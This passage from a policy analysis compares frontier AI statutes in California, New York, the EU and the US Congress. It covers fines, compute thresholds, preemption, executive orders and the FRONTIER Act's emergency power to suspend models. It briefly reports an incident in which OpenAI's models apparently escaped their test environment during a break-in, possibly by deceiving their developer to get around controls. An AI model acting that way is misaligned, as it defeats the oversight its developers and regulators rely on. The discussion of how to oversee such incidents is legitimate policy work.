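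On these figures, California's maximum penalty equals the cost of about nine hours of delay, and New York's equals the cost of about 20 hours. A company that cared only about money would therefore release the model and pay the penalty in either state. The European Union's maximum equals the cost of almost 110 days, far more than the delay would cost.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its likelihood as much as its size. With a delay costing $247 million and a maximum fine of $900 million, the company would expect to save money by breaking the European rules if it put the chance of the maximum fine below about 27%. The Commission has not yet fined any developer under these rules, and a first offender would probably not get the maximum. Until the Commission does fine a developer, the rules may deter companies less than the maximum fine suggests.

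Companies have other reasons to comply. A finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk would help shareholders and injured customers in their own lawsuits, and could drive away business customers. Still, the penalties are small compared with what American officials can do without a frontier AI statute. Anthropic expected the measures that followed its dispute with the Pentagon to reduce its 2026 revenue by far more than the amount of the largest European fine in this example.

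### Where the statutes are weak

All three laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, a measure that becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models will exceed the thresholds, and their developers will fall under rules meant for the frontier. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds in a year, matching a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would then take about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. A developer can also distil a large model into a smaller one, and the state laws do not clearly count the computing power that went into the larger model.

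Another gap in the state laws is that their main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report a critical incident, and owe no penalty under SB 53.

The definition of such an incident is also narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently caused none of these. It might still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could argue that this did not happen or that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour. California law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the incident that has most worried safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

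Enforcement takes people with scarce skills. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, Agence Europe reports, and the Omnibus has since given the office more to supervise. It can appoint outside experts, but many of the best already work for developers or have contracts with them. New York can at least charge developers for the cost of its new office. Under SB 53, incident reports go to an agency that otherwise deals mainly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

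Finally, statutes are slow to change. New York's law will take effect almost 19 months after the legislature first passed it. In California, the Department of Technology must advise on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The EU took eight months to pass the Omnibus, which mostly postponed deadlines. But the EU is better prepared for thresholds becoming outdated, because the Commission can adjust the computing threshold without a new statute and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

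## How long executive schemes last and how they collide with state law

Statutes are slow to change, so their thresholds go out of date, but they are also hard to undo. Executive Order 14409 lacks that protection. A later president could quickly end the access scheme, as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty, and the state laws would remain. Trump has been trying to override those laws since December 2025, but an executive order cannot do that by itself. Congress can, and bills now before it would override them.

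### How each instrument ends

| Instrument | Who can end it | What that takes | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any president | A signature | Order 14110 lasted almost 15 months |
| Testing agreement | Usually either side | Written notice, often of 30 or 60 days | CAISI had renegotiated its two oldest agreements by May 2026 |
| Agency rule | The agency that made it | A new rule with reasons, usually after public comment | BIS deleted its export classification for model weights after 22 months |
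| Federal statute | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | A vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it | Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| State statute | The state legislature, a court, or Congress through a law that overrides it | A vote or a judgment | New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect |

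BIS never enforced the classification for model weights, so the rule had little effect long before the agency deleted it. The White House could likewise end the access scheme in practice, without formally revoking it, by no longer reviewing models.

A policy made informally can be harder to end than to start. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. The programme had begun as a departmental memorandum, but hundreds of thousands of people had come to rely on it, and the department had not properly considered that. A hospital with early access to a frontier model might try the same argument if officials ended the scheme. The argument would probably fail, because the hospital would have to show what the government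 had promised it, and the framework is secret.

### What can outlast an order

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from Biden's presidency, but they continued after his executive order ended. The centre's staff kept their methods, their security clearances and their contacts at the companies. A new office without these would have found most of the later testing much harder.

The temporary threshold of 10^26 operations set by Biden's order is now in the California and New York statutes, and the main House bill on frontier AI uses it too.

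Industry habits can also survive, because a company that has built a secure way to share unreleased models has already done most of the work needed to share them again. Companies share less reliably when doing so delays a launch, as British testers found. An office can also survive but lose much of its usefulness, as CAISI did when it stopped publishing reports.

### Why an order cannot displace state law

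Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which covers the Constitution, treaties and federal laws made under the Constitution. This is called preemption. An agency rule can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency. A presidential order cannot preempt state law unless it rests on a statute or a constitutional power.

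President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to carry out an international court's judgment about Mexican nationals on death row. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state, even though the matter involved foreign relations, where the president's powers are unusually broad.

Trump would be in an even weaker position if he declared California's SB 53 void. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Courts are wary of reading much into proposals Congress rejects, but a similar rejection helped defeat Truman in the steel seizure case.

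### The order of December 2025

The order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 did not declare any state law void. It told federal agencies to attack state AI laws by other means:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states, for example on the ground that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and to withhold some money under a $42 billion broadband programme from the states that had them.
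- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state rules.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the interstate commerce argument harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. SB 53 similarly affects companies elsewhere, but it does not favour Californian developers over others, and courts most readily strike down laws that discriminate in that way.

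Funding conditions are legally uncertain too. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the money, and an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own. A state could reasonably object that Congress approved the broadband money to connect homes to the internet. But the threat could work even if it is unlawful, because a state that badly needs the money may soften its AI law rather than spend two years in court.

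The Justice Department has also joined a private lawsuit, filing in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that create realistic nude images from ordinary photographs (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI sued on First Amendment grounds on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed.

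The ruling leaves the First Amendment question largely open, and it concerns a law very different from SB 53. It does show that the December order gave the company and its federal allies no federal rule to enforce, so they had to look for a constitutional right that Minnesota might have violated.

The FTC's July 2026 proposed policy on state laws that alter a model's outputs follows the order more directly. It has little to do with frontier safety laws, which mostly require companies to publish and report information. SB 53 has remained in force.

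### From the March recommendations to the FRONTIER Act

In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, while letting states keep their general laws, protections for children and control over their own purchasing. It opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI and did not propose a duty to submit models for testing. Its plan would therefore have removed the state duties on frontier developers without putting much in their place.

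In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes the draft as an attempt to write existing federal programmes into law, which would protect them from a change of president. Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

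After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the draft's Commerce Department provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, the same week news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. One of the four, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

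The bill's duties grow with a developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Size | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire an independent auditor every year |
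| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill narrows a gap in the state laws by counting development spending, so a heavily funded start-up with modest revenue could qualify as large. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the computing threshold, and so could not lower it to cover dangerous models if training methods produce them with less computing power.

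The verifiers would be private organisations, independent of the AI industry and licensed by the Under Secretary. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says they would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, but it mentions no right for CAISI to test a model. Officials could read a verifier's full report and order an extra assessment. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days, which is considerably more than it has learned from the access scheme. A developer that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

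In return, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as targets. States also could not require developers to give outside assessors access to models for these purposes, which would rule out a state version of pre-release testing. Florida's case against OpenAI would probably survive, because the bill exempts general laws that do not single out AI developers.

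Trahan's office, in a press release reposted by Capitol Releases, calls the bill's preemption narrower than the draft's. It is narrower in subject matter, but it has no end date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years. The bill's preemption also has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework duty months before the federal duty began, a gap Congress could close by adding one sentence to the bill.

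The bill has won support from some groups that disliked the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supports it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. AVERI has an interest in audits, but the assessment may still be right.

### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers development and a company's internal use as well as release. The procedure has four stages:

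1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
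4. Before then, the Secretary can issue a final order based on written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. In the hypothetical example of a company with $30 billion in revenue, the new model earned an extra $8.2 million a day. The $10 million penalty would exceed that gain, but the $1 million penalty for breaking the bill's ordinary rules would do so only if the company had committed several violations at once.

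This procedure gives a developer much more than Anthropic got in June 2026, including a hearing and written conditions for ending the order. But a developer would hardly get to a judge any sooner, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Controls as short as those of June could therefore end without a ruling again.

An exception covers claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. A company probably could not use it to argue that officials had applied a valid power to punish its speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon. The company could therefore have no access to a court for up to 45 days in the kind of case where it most needs one.

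The definition of the risk is also loose. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, a Secretary who wanted to use the power broadly could read "imminent" as adding very little.

To keep officials from bypassing its procedure, the bill would bar every federal official, including the president, from limiting a model by any other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Yet Lutnick based his June letter on export control law and the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could give the same reasons and say that the new law did not apply. The bill covers action based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a court might look behind the official reasons, but courts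 are reluctant to do that on national security questions.

### Other bills and their prospects

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model. Officials could ask for the code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closest to turning the request in Trump's order into a legal duty. It went to committee, and the Senate has not voted on it.

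A narrower U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require some developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators failed to agree on a bill that would have let a developer go to federal court if the government blocked its model. According to Stan, relaying Reuters, the main negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text. They disagreed over who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

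The two chambers of Congress have dozens of AI bills before them, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

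### The Clayton task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

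The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it at 1 February. At the meeting, members asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. The third is the most relevant to a power to stop a release, and is broader than the cyber benchmark in Order 14409.

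Three committees divide the work, according to 杨 (2026) in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. Emil Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on enforcement and accountability. Michael played a part in Anthropic's blacklisting, so his appointment will not reassure developers who worry about favouritism.

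Clayton told CNBC later in October that recommendations would come soon, but he would not give a date. By early December the task force had apparently not proposed a law. The most concrete development was the December timetable for the companies' voluntary pledges, agreed at a meeting that Ferguson attended. Like the access scheme, the task force depends on the president, and Congress does not have to act on its report.

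### The case for a power to block release

Voluntary testing does not give the government the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should have that power, with protection against officials who favour some companies over others.

Anthropic's experience is the strongest reason to be wary of the new power. The officials who would hold it belong to the same government that, in Judge Lin's view, punished the company for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows how readily courts may defer to officials on security. Amodei could reply that officials already have a blunter power over exports and that a statute would at least require reasons and set deadlines. That reply holds only if the statute replaces the export power. If the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act failed, officials could choose whichever power suited them.

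OpenAI has put more emphasis on a single national standard. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had a testing agreement with a federal centre such as CAISI or had signed the European code of practice. That would reward companies for giving the government access, which the access scheme itself does poorly. But a state would be exchanging a duty that only its legislature can repeal for an agreement that it cannot read and that the developer could probably end on notice. The proposal would be much easier to defend if the exemption ended whenever the agreement did.

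New York copied most of California's frontier safety law, which weakens the usual argument for a national standard, that companies cannot cope with fifty sets of rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law mirror what the industry already does. Developers have a better case for uniform rules on stopping a model, because it would make little sense for a release to be legal in one state and suspended in the next.

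Some AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that large companies would use it to keep out rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who are allowed to agree on when to release products can also agree to protect their profits. But a developer that waits alone may lose its customers. A statute that made every frontier developer wait under the same conditions would solve that problem without letting the companies make the rules.

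Opponents of licensing, such as Sacks, have the strongest case against a rule that no model may be released without approval. Such a rule would slow companies even when their models were harmless, and a backlog at a small agency could delay every release. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act is different because companies can release their models unless the Secretary acts.

Rejecting a statute doesn't keep officials out of release decisions, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. Opponents of a statute who want to keep officials out would themselves need a law that narrows the export power or requires a judge to approve within days any use of it against a model.
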